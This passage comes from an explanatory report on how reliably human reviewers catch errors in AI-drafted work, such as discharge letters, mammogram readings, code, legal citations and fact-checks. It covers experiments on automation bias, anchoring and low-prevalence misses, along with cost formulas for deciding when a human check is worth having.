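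Sánchez presents this explanation as an untested hypothesis, but it has some support. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research showing that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The screening trials provide no catch rate because they measured what the doctor and the AI found together, not how many of the AI's errors the doctor corrected.

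### Anchoring on the suggested answer

Once people have seen a suggested answer, they tend to stay close to it, even when they could have worked out a better one. Psychologists call this anchoring. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strongly suggestions affect radiologists by asking 27 of them to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. An AI system appeared to suggest a grade for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

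| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The most experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, although they had the image in front of them. Their accuracy was 82.3% with correct suggestions and 45.5% with wrong ones, but this difference does not show how much worse they did with wrong suggestions than they would have done with none. As Sánchez points out, the readings had no real consequences, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher share than radiologists would see from a system in clinical use. The experiment is therefore better evidence that wrong suggestions mislead radiologists than of how large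 the effect would be in a hospital.

Reviewers anchor on suggestions from people too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same incorrect advice from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which found that the source matters in some cases. According to Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, more than 1,300 teachers in Greece saw a piece of student work in their own subject, a checklist of what was right and wrong in it, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from an AI and others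 that it came from a human colleague.

The researchers then measured how far each teacher's final mark was from the fair one. A teacher who accepted the 5 would be 3 points away. Silicon Canals, an online publication, reports the paper's averages.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, mark labelled human | Average gap, mark labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

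Goulas and colleagues estimate that when the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% (0.30 points) larger. The simple averages differ by less, 0.20 points or 14%, presumably because the estimate adjusts for other differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

The gap is not a catch rate, since a teacher who raised a mark from 5 to 6.5 corrected half of the error. But the table shows that most of the remaining error had nothing to do with the AI label, since teachers who thought a colleague had given the harsh mark still ended up 1.38 points from the fair one on average. An organisation that hid the AI's role from its reviewers would probably gain little. The checklist made the fair mark easy to work out, so access to the right answer is not enough to make reviewers fully correct an error.

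The effect occurred even though the teachers generally rated AI as less fair and less competent than a human colleague, and most did not want to use it for grading. But those who saw a harsh AI mark tended to credit the system with ability and responsibility, as if severity were a sign of rigour. In the researchers' analysis, these two ratings account for over half of the effect. That explanation is less secure than the 22% figure, because the researchers randomly assigned the labels but could only ask teachers for their opinions.

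### Fluent text makes wrong answers convincing

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment at Boston Consulting Group. In one part, 373 consultants had to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, given all the material, would get it wrong.

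Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6%, and for a group that also received a short course on using it, 60%. On average, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. (The paper's abstract calls this "19% less likely", but relative to the group without AI the fall is about 23%.)

Graders who did not know the right answer scored the recommendations from 1 to 10 on how coherent and persuasive they were. Even among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with AI scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it. A partner who judged these recommendations by the quality of the argument would therefore have been more likely to approve a wrong answer if AI had helped write it.

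The experiment does not provide a catch rate because the consultants could use GPT-4 as they liked instead of reviewing a fixed draft, and some may never have seen its wrong answer. The model also dates from April 2023, and a current one might well solve the task. The result still matters for review because most of the consultants without AI found the answer, so lack of skill cannot explain why fewer of those with AI did.

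### Errors of omission

Sánchez describes an experiment on AI omissions, which, unlike false statements, give the reviewer nothing to question. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that eye tracking showed the readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without AI, so it isolates the harm from a missing prompt better than Dratsch's experiment isolates the harm from a wrong one.

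More than one reviewer can miss the same omission in a text. In one note that Zhou and colleagues examined, the doctor dictated a prescription for the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN" (as needed), but the software dropped "PRN". Both the transcriptionist and the doctor who signed the note missed the error, leaving an instruction to take the drug every four hours regardless of pain.

Doctors notice some omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. When they found inaccuracies, they reported missing or confusing information more often than invented content. Their comments include only the omissions they noticed, so the true number was probably higher.

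Omissions are sometimes easier to catch than incorrect statements. The students in Skitka's flight simulator handled the aid's missing alerts better than its wrong instructions, but they had gauges that showed every event. Someone reading only a draft has nothing comparable to check it against.

### Which kinds of expertise help

Reviewers who know the subject well catch more errors. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study caught more than twice as many wrong suggestions as the least experienced. In the programming study, beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern matches the radiologists'. The less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so their confidence would not have shown who needed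 help.

Familiarity with AI does not seem to help reviewers catch errors. Participants who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at finding the silent defects. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* reports that the Greek teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The consultants who took the short course on GPT-4 did worse than those who just received the tool, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

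Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Some received a language model's advice unaltered, while others received advice with serious errors planted in three of the six cases. The doctors who received the faulty advice reasoned less accurately. The course therefore did not fully protect them from the errors, but the trial cannot show whether it helped, because every participant had taken it.

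An organisation choosing reviewers should therefore look first for people who know the subject well enough to do the work themselves. But even the best groups in these experiments missed around half of the errors.

### Time, confidence and alertness

In the programming study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference is time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so making everyone spend 11 minutes would not necessarily raise the catch rate as much as the gap suggests. Dell'Acqua's consultants worked 18% to 30% faster with AI, but on this task they reached a wrong answer. An organisation that adopts AI to save time is likely to put pressure on the time reviewers need for a proper check.

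Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have missed something. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how sure they were that their program met all the requirements. In 79% of the cases where a silent defect remained, participants answered 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, but only for comparing tasks done by the same person. Participants gave higher ratings on tasks they had checked more than usual, but those who gave high ratings in general were not necessarily more careful than others.

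Reviewers' alertness also changes from one item to the next. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so this evidence is weak, but it fits interviews in which participants described relaxing once the agent seemed to be doing well. A reviewer who has just found an error may be most alert for the next draft and return to normal soon after.

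### Overruling correct output

Reviewers who accept bad suggestions can also reject good ones. When the suggested grade was right, Dratsch's very experienced radiologists still gave a different one 17.7% of the time. That is a false correction rate, s, of about 0.18. With 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, p was 0.3, and the formula for the residual error rate gives

0.3 × (1 − 0.455) + 0.7 × 0.177 = 0.287

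The most experienced group therefore left about 29% of the grades wrong, compared with 30% if they had copied every suggestion. The inexperienced group left 38% wrong, which is worse than copying. Radiologists often disagree about these grades, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable differences of opinion. The false correction rate should be much lower for a drug dose that the reviewer can look up.

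In other experiments, people gave AI too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a study with professional radiologists, found that AI predictions did not always improve the radiologists' performance, partly because they underweighted the predictions. Sánchez describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked on difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have prompted the model badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

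These findings are consistent with automation bias. A reviewer who cannot tell good output from bad will accept some errors and overrule some correct answers. The proportion of each depends on the task and on how much the reviewer trusts the system.

### Choosing a starting figure

In the running example, the hospital's doctors know their patients, and they read the drafted discharge summary before signing it. Until the hospital has its own measurements, a value of d between 0.3 and 0.5 seems reasonable. The hospital could justify a value near 0.9 only if someone checked every line against the record, as the transcriptionists did with the recording, and only for errors that such a check can reveal.

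There are reasons to estimate near the bottom of that range. In Biro's experiment, 22% of the drafts were faulty, and in Dratsch's, 30% of the test suggestions were. Errors are rarer in most real queues, which makes them easier to miss. On the other hand, some participants in the programming study said they put in less effort because nothing depended on the result. A doctor whose patient could be harmed may check more carefully, but may also be rushed, with another 20 letters to sign.

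The type of error affects the catch rate even more than the type of reviewer does. In the programming study, the catch rate ranged from 8% for the hardest silent defect to 75% for the easiest. Suppose 80% of a tool's errors are a type that reviewers catch 75% of the time, and the other 20% are a type they catch 8% of the time. The overall catch rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.08, or about 62%. If a new version of the tool reverses these proportions, the same reviewers will catch only 21% with the same effort. A hospital should therefore estimate d separately for wrong doses, missing warnings and other important types of error, and should not assume that last year's figures still hold after the supplier updates the model.

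## Working out whether a human check is worth having

A check costs money and sometimes introduces mistakes, so it is worth having only if the errors it removes would have cost more. That depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. A reviewer who saves a hospital a lot of money while its drafting tool is poor can cost more than they save once the tool improves, even if they work as before.

### The gain from checking one item

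The calculation uses the error rate p, the catch rate d and the false correction rate s. It also uses L, the average amount of money lost when a wrong item goes out, and c, the cost of checking one item, which is mostly the reviewer's time.

Without a check, a share p of the items is wrong, so the expected loss per item is Lp. With a check, the share still wrong is the residual error rate, p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s, and the organisation also pays c. The difference between the two is

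gain per item = Lp − L[p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s] − c = L(pd − (1 − p)s) − c

Here pd is the share of items that the reviewer puts right, and (1 − p)s is the share that the reviewer spoils.

Suppose a wrong discharge letter costs the hospital $5,000 on average, counting everything from extra phone calls to readmissions, and a doctor's check costs $40. As before, the doctor catches 60% of the wrong letters and introduces an error into 1% of the correct ones.

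| AI error rate | Letters corrected, per 1,000 | Letters spoiled, per 1,000 | Gain per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 8 | $520 |
| 5% | 30 | 9.5 | $62.50 |
| 3% | 18 | 9.7 | $1.50 |
| 1% | 6 | 9.9 | −$59.50 |

When 1% of the letters are wrong, the doctor spoils more letters than he or she corrects. Even a free check would then cost the hospital $19.50 per letter in added errors. The check stops improving accuracy when pd = (1 − p)s, which gives

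p = s/(d + s) = 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%

To pay for itself as well, the check needs a higher error rate:

p = (s + c/L)/(d + s) = 0.018/0.61, or about 3%

Between 1.6% and 3%, the check makes the letters more accurate, but the improvement is worth less than the doctor's time.

The answer is also sensitive to the catch rate, d. In the experiments on people approving fluent drafts, catch rates were mostly between 0.3 and 0.5, not 0.6. With 5% of letters wrong, checking gains $37.50 per letter if the doctor catches half of the wrong ones, but loses $12.50 per letter if the doctor catches 30%.

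L is usually the hardest figure to estimate, but a manager can instead work out the value above which the check pays, which is c divided by (pd − (1 − p)s). At a 5% error rate, that is 40/0.0205, or about $1,950. Judging whether a wrong letter costs more than $1,950 is much easier than estimating exactly what it costs.

### High stakes and rare errors

When errors are more expensive, a check can pay for itself at a lower error rate, because each correction saves more and the check costs the same. How much lower that rate can be depends on how often the reviewer spoils correct work. The table shows the break-even error rate for a $40 check by a reviewer who catches 60% of errors.

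| Loss from an error | Reviewer spoils 1% | Reviewer spoils 0.1% | Reviewer spoils none |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 14.8% | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| $5,000 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| $50,000 | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.13% |
| $500,000 | 1.7% | 0.18% | 0.013% |

If an error costs $500,000 and the reviewer never introduces errors, the check is worth having even when only one item in 7,500 is wrong. But if the reviewer introduces errors into 1% of correct items, the check isn't worth having at error rates below 1.6%, however much each error costs, because the reviewer would add more errors than they removed. In high-stakes work, it is therefore very important that reviewers look up the source before they change anything.

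The formula also uses the same cost for the reviewer's mistakes and the AI's, but these costs often differ. Suppose a fake citation in a court filing costs a law firm $50,000 in penalties and lost business, while deleting a real one by mistake costs $500 because it slightly weakens the argument. If 1% of citations are fake, the check is worth 0.01 × 0.6 × 50,000 − 0.99 × 0.01 × 500 − 40, or about $255 per citation. A firm that used $50,000 for both kinds of mistake would calculate a loss of $235 per citation and might drop a valuable check.

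Penalties can raise L enough to keep people checking. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs because they risk sanctions, malpractice claims and damage to their reputation if they don't. The court cases described earlier show that some lawyers skip the check anyway, so a high L doesn't guarantee that people will check.

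### Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare

The table of gains kept the catch rate at 60% while the AI improved. In practice, people tend to find a smaller share of errors when there are fewer to find. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where people look for a target in a picture. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50% to 1%. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

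The effect also occurs in professionals. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. The radiologists in the clinic missed a much higher share of the same cancers, up to 30% according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. This is unusually good evidence because the cases were identical and the readings where cancer was rare were part of real clinical work.

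Researchers have explained the low-prevalence effect in more than one way. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it as a shift in criterion, where people want stronger evidence before they report a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, after testing 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. Both could happen to a doctor who has just read 40 good letters in a row.

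If people want stronger evidence before they object, they should also raise fewer false alarms. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that, among people labelling data, misses increased and false alarms decreased as targets became rarer. For the hospital, that would mean a lower s as well as a lower d. Suppose the error rate is 5% and the doctors become less suspicious, so that d falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and s from 1% to 0.2%. The gain per letter drops from $62.50 to $25.50. A manager who allowed only for the lower catch rate would calculate a loss of $12.50 per letter and might drop a check that was still worthwhile.

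Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce missed errors. In the labelling experiments, combining several people's judgments reduced errors in most conditions, but it did not reduce misses in one condition with 10% prevalence, where individuals missed more than half of the targets. If three people each independently miss 60% of errors and the majority decides, the group misses about 65%.

The effect is also hard to reduce. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven methods, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. The only one that increased detection of rare targets was giving people bursts of trials in which targets were common and they learned whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

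None of these experiments involved people checking AI-drafted text, and comparing a letter with a patient's record is different from scanning a picture, so Wolfe's 30% doesn't belong in the formula. But an organisation that measured its catch rate while the AI made many errors should expect that rate to be lower after the AI improves.

### Reviewers check less when the AI is better

Careful checking is also less worthwhile when there is less to find, so even a sensible reviewer would spend less time on a better AI's drafts. Lijo (2026) calculates how much less in *Counting the Bandages*. In this model, an error takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Fixing an error during the check takes R minutes, while missing one adds K minutes of work later.

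After V minutes, the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is p × e^(−V/κ). The next minute of checking has about a 1 in κ chance of finding that error if it is there, and finding it saves K − R minutes. The reviewer should continue until the expected saving from one more minute is worth exactly one minute. At that point

share of drafts still wrong = κ/(K − R)

With Lijo's example values of κ = 5, R = 10 and K = 600, this is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The formula does not include the AI's error rate, so the reviewer should stop at the same residual error rate whether the AI is good or bad.

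| AI error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Drafts still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5% |

A better AI therefore saves time but doesn't make the final work more accurate until it is good enough to use without a check. The model assumes that reviewers know the true error rate and never spoil correct work. If they do spoil some, the AI error rate below which they should stop checking is higher.

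Trusting the AI too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If 20% of drafts are wrong but the reviewer believes only 2% are, they check each draft for about 4 minutes instead of 16 and let 8.5% of drafts through with an error. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but the organisation loses 33.5 minutes once it counts the time needed to deal with the extra errors. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only about 7 minutes. A reviewer who is unsure of the error rate is therefore better off erring on the high side.

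Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked financial figures in short briefs against company filings. In one comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. No errors got through when Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, but when Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the final briefs were wrong. This matters to organisations that use one model to check another, though it doesn't show how people would behave.

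The same reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, and switched between the two at an error rate somewhere between 2% and 5%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) predicts similar abrupt changes in people too. In its mathematical model, a small improvement in the AI can lead a worker to stop checking its output and accept it unread.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, the first 12 for practice. The job needed strong maths, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills, so Dell'Acqua knew which candidates deserved an interview. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others received recommendations from a system that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time, and Dell'Acqua told them how accurate it was.

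| AI's own accuracy | Time per application | Recruiters followed the AI | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 seconds | | 72% |
| About 75% | 30 seconds | 53% | 75% |
| About 85% | 19 seconds | 74% | 74% |
| Over 99% | 19 seconds | 85% | 85% |

(The times and accuracies with AI come from adding the paper's estimated effects to the averages without AI.)

Recruiters clearly spent less time when they had the 85% system than when they had the 75% one. The evidence that they were also less accurate is weaker. The one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.5). The difference was larger on a ten-point scale that combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence, but that result is borderline (p = 0.05 to 0.06). The number of times recruiters clicked to read more about a candidate did not differ significantly either.

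Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get better results from a worse AI. That follows if a person has to make the final decision, but the table suggests it would be simpler to accept the better AI's recommendations without a human check. Recruiters who copied every recommendation from the 85% system would have been right about 85% of the time, compared with the 74% they achieved. The value of pd − (1 − p)s was about −0.11 for the 85% system and close to zero for the 75% system. With the 85% system, the human check therefore lowered accuracy as well as costing money.

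Without AI, these recruiters were right 72% of the time, and the applications did not contain the test scores that would have settled the question. A doctor who can open the drug chart is much better placed to check the AI's output. The experiment is a warning about reviewers who know less than the AI and have no reliable source to check it against.

### When people make strong output worse

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, found a similar pattern in longer written work. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a report or interpreting the results of a business experiment. Merali randomly gave each person either no AI or one of 13 language models, and experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. For the tasks that needed no outside tools, they also graded answers the models had produced alone.

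People working without AI received an average grade of 3.52. The grades of models working alone rose by 0.51 for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them, and the best models averaged above 6. People working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. They improved on the work of weak models, which scored 3.3 to 3.7 alone, but those using the strongest models handed in worse work than the model produced alone.

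The participants had good reason to hand in the better version, since a grade of 5 or more doubled their pay. Merali suggests that they could improve only work that was slightly better than their own, and that they made anything stronger worse, bringing it closer to their own level. Alternatively, many participants may never have seen the model's best answer, perhaps because they asked for help with only part of the task.

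The second explanation is hard to rule out because Merali tested assisted production and didn't ask participants to find problems in a finished draft. The grades also measured overall quality, which includes much more than factual errors, so the experiment provides no value for d or s. It does show that an organisation shouldn't assume adding a person improves the output of a strong model. The direct test is to grade a sample of drafts before and after review, without telling the graders which is which.

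### Comparing checked AI work with work done by hand

The formula compares checking an AI draft with sending it out unchecked. Many professionals cannot send out unchecked drafts, so their choice is between using AI with a check and doing the work themselves. For them, using AI is worthwhile only if the check takes less time than the AI saves.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, estimated this for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, which covers 44 occupations. On a set of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and another expert needed 109 minutes to assess a model's attempt. Suppose the expert asks the model once, reviews the result, and redoes the whole task if the result is not good enough. If H is the time to do the task by hand, M the model's time, R the review time and w the share of results that are good enough, then

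expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, and graders preferred its work to the expert's 39% of the time. The expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The expert is therefore 1.12 times as fast with AI as without it, although the model alone was 90 times as fast. The last column below gives the results if the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough.

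| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed of model alone | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Experts would have been faster without AI than with GPT-4o. Trying the model once saves time only if wH is greater than M + R, where w is the share of attempts that are good enough, H is the time an expert takes to do the task alone, M is the time the model takes, and R is the time spent on review. The model's work therefore has to be good enough about 28% of the time just to make up for the review time.

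Some of these assumptions are unfavorable to AI. An expert can often repair a draft without starting again, and a draft can be usable without being better than the expert's own work. Lijo therefore calculates a range for the speedup with GPT-5. If every draft were usable or took no time to fix, the speedup would be 404/113.5, or 3.56, so the true figure lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Current models are much better than GPT-5, which should move the figure up within that range. But as long as an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each result, even a perfect and instant model could make the work only 3.7 times as fast, and any further speedup would have to come from quicker checking.

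Other assumptions are too optimistic. The calculation treats review as perfect, although experiments suggest that reviewers miss many errors. It also leaves out the damage from catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. In a separate analysis, experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, for example because a patient would have received the wrong diagnosis. These failures make up less than 2% of all its results, but a few of them can do enough damage to outweigh the time saved on everything else.

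Lijo quantifies this trade-off using the consulting experiment described earlier, in which consultants with GPT-4 finished sooner but were more often wrong. They saved between 7 and 12 minutes each. Given the extra wrong answers, the AI was worth using only if correcting a wrong answer cost the firm less than about 48 minutes of a consultant's time.

### Editing drafts that are not wrong

Reviewers also spend time changing drafts that contain no errors. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) studied this at Dartmouth in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, using replies to patients' portal messages. They collected 146,000 exchanges between patients and primary care clinicians, but used nearly all of them to train models and ran their tests on sets of 100 to 300 messages. A judging model compared each AI draft with a clinician's reply and counted what the clinician would have to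 add or delete.

The best models would have reduced the clinician's edits by 25% to 26%, about as much as using a different clinician's reply as the draft (24%). Clinicians evidently differ so much in what they want to tell patients that most of this editing can't be due to factual errors. The hospital would be wrong to count every edit as an error when it estimates p.

A 25% reduction in edits also doesn't mean a 25% saving in time. Drafts from the best general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, contained 43% of what the clinician wanted to say, but only 20% of their content was worth keeping. For a ten-sentence reply, the draft would have about four useful sentences and 17 to delete. The clinician saves time only if reading and deleting 17 sentences is faster than writing four, and nobody timed this.

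In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, a news report on the paper, Shryock (2026) states that AI drafts "often create more editing work than they save". That could be true of some drafts, especially long ones, but the paper does not show it. The paper estimates a modest reduction in edits and includes no observations of clinicians at work.

Counting edits also leaves out the effort of noticing what a draft is missing. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. A clinician who only deletes unwanted sentences from a model's draft will usually send a reply that doesn't ask about symptoms.

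### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that the effort of checking AI output will often cancel the benefit of using it in law. Lawyers are answerable for everything they submit and often can't see how a model reached its answer, so they have to verify all of it. They need to do more checking as AI makes them more efficient. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis and adds that mistakes do more harm to clients as people trust AI more. Above the Law, a legal news site, repeats the paper's conclusion that people have "grossly overestimated" AI's net value to legal practice.

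*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a reply in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, rejects the argument. It argues that verification is not extra work, because lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from a blank page, even with the checking included. People also misstate judgments and rely on summaries they haven't verified, so it says the fair comparison is with real lawyers rather than perfect ones. The reply points out that Yuvaraj has no measurements of how long lawyers take with and without AI. It offers none of its own, although it refers to a study of firms that use these tools.

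In the comments, a lawyer with more than 30 years in practice objects that invented cases are a different kind of problem. A lawyer who finds a case in a textbook knows it exists, but may search for a long time for a case an AI made up before concluding that it does not exist.

Part of the disagreement is about which check the lawyer has to do. Suppose a brief takes ten hours by hand, six for research and four for writing. If the lawyer instead spends two hours reading the cases cited in an AI draft and one hour editing it, AI saves seven hours. But reading the cited cases won't reveal a binding decision the draft left out. If the lawyer repeats all six hours of research to look for one, the saving falls to three hours, and heavy rewriting could use up the rest. Yuvaraj's argument is therefore strongest where a proper check means redoing the work, and much weaker where the lawyer can compare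 the draft with a source.

Higher stakes don't necessarily make a check slower either. They increase L, which justifies more checking, but reading a case takes the same time whether the client stands to lose $5,000 or $5 million. Checking takes longer when nobody knows where the errors are, because the reviewer then has to check everything. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes a lawyer who has no measured failure rates for the tool as being in this position. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion allows less verification when earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results, but a lawyer who can't run such a test has to verify everything or accept a significant risk.

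How much testing that would take depends on the break-even error rate. The hospital can drop its check once fewer than 3% of the letters are wrong. As calculated earlier, it would need to test about 100 letters to show this if none is wrong. If one is wrong, it would need about 160. If an error cost $50,000 and the reviewers spoiled only 0.1% of correct letters, the break-even rate would be 0.3%, and the hospital would need about 1,000 letters without an error after every change of model. For high-stakes work, it may therefore be cheaper to keep checking than to prove that the check is unnecessary.

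## Choosing which outputs a person checks

A hospital that checks every AI-written discharge letter spends most of its doctors' reviewing time on letters that are already correct. It could instead check a random sample, the letters in which an error would do the most harm, or the letters for which the AI's confidence score is lowest. Selective review saves time, but any errors in the unchecked letters reach the patient's family doctor.

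Checking a random sample removes errors only in proportion to the sample's size. Doctors who check a random 20% of AI-drafted letters and catch 60% of the errors in them remove 12% of all the errors. Reviewers can instead select by stakes, for example by checking every letter for a patient on insulin or blood thinners. This may not find more errors per letter than a random sample, but the errors it finds matter more. Checking the letters the AI is least confident about should find more errors per letter. This works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong and the reviewer does better than the AI on those letters.

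### Comparing the person with the AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) develops a rule for deciding which cases to give to people and tests it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether short statements from a database built on Wikipedia were true or false. GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these probabilities.

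If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when x is below it. Because x is calibrated, its chance of being right is max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. This is 80% at x = 0.8 and also at x = 0.2, where the AI is fairly sure that the statement is false. V(x) is the chance that a person judges the statement correctly after seeing x and looking for evidence. The AI should decide alone where

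max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

and a person should decide the other cases.

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI, because they could always copy its answer when they had no better one. In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested what real people do by asking 1,501 Americans to judge 30 statements each. Participants saw x, had a link to a Google search and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. The table shows the estimated accuracy at three values of x.

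| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person shown the probability is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | AI |

In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, people did better than the AI only when it put the probability that a statement was true between 0.33 and 0.69. Outside that range they overruled it too often, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. When participants were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while giving the AI's advice its proper weight would add only 0.1.

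Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was certain were true (x = 1) than on those where it was completely unsure (x = 0.5). This seems to have hurt their overall accuracy only a little.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

In September 2024 the researchers tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every arrangement. The last column below shows the average time people spent per statement, counting statements the AI decided as zero.

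| Arrangement | Correct | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI advice | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without advice | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

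GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Giving people only the uncertain cases was therefore more accurate than using GPT-4o alone. It was also more accurate than having people decide every case, and it took less than half as much of their time.

Seeing the AI's probability helped people when they had to decide every case, but made almost no difference when they decided only the uncertain ones. The difference there, 74.9% versus 74.7%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). This makes sense, because a fact-checker learns very little from a probability of 0.55.

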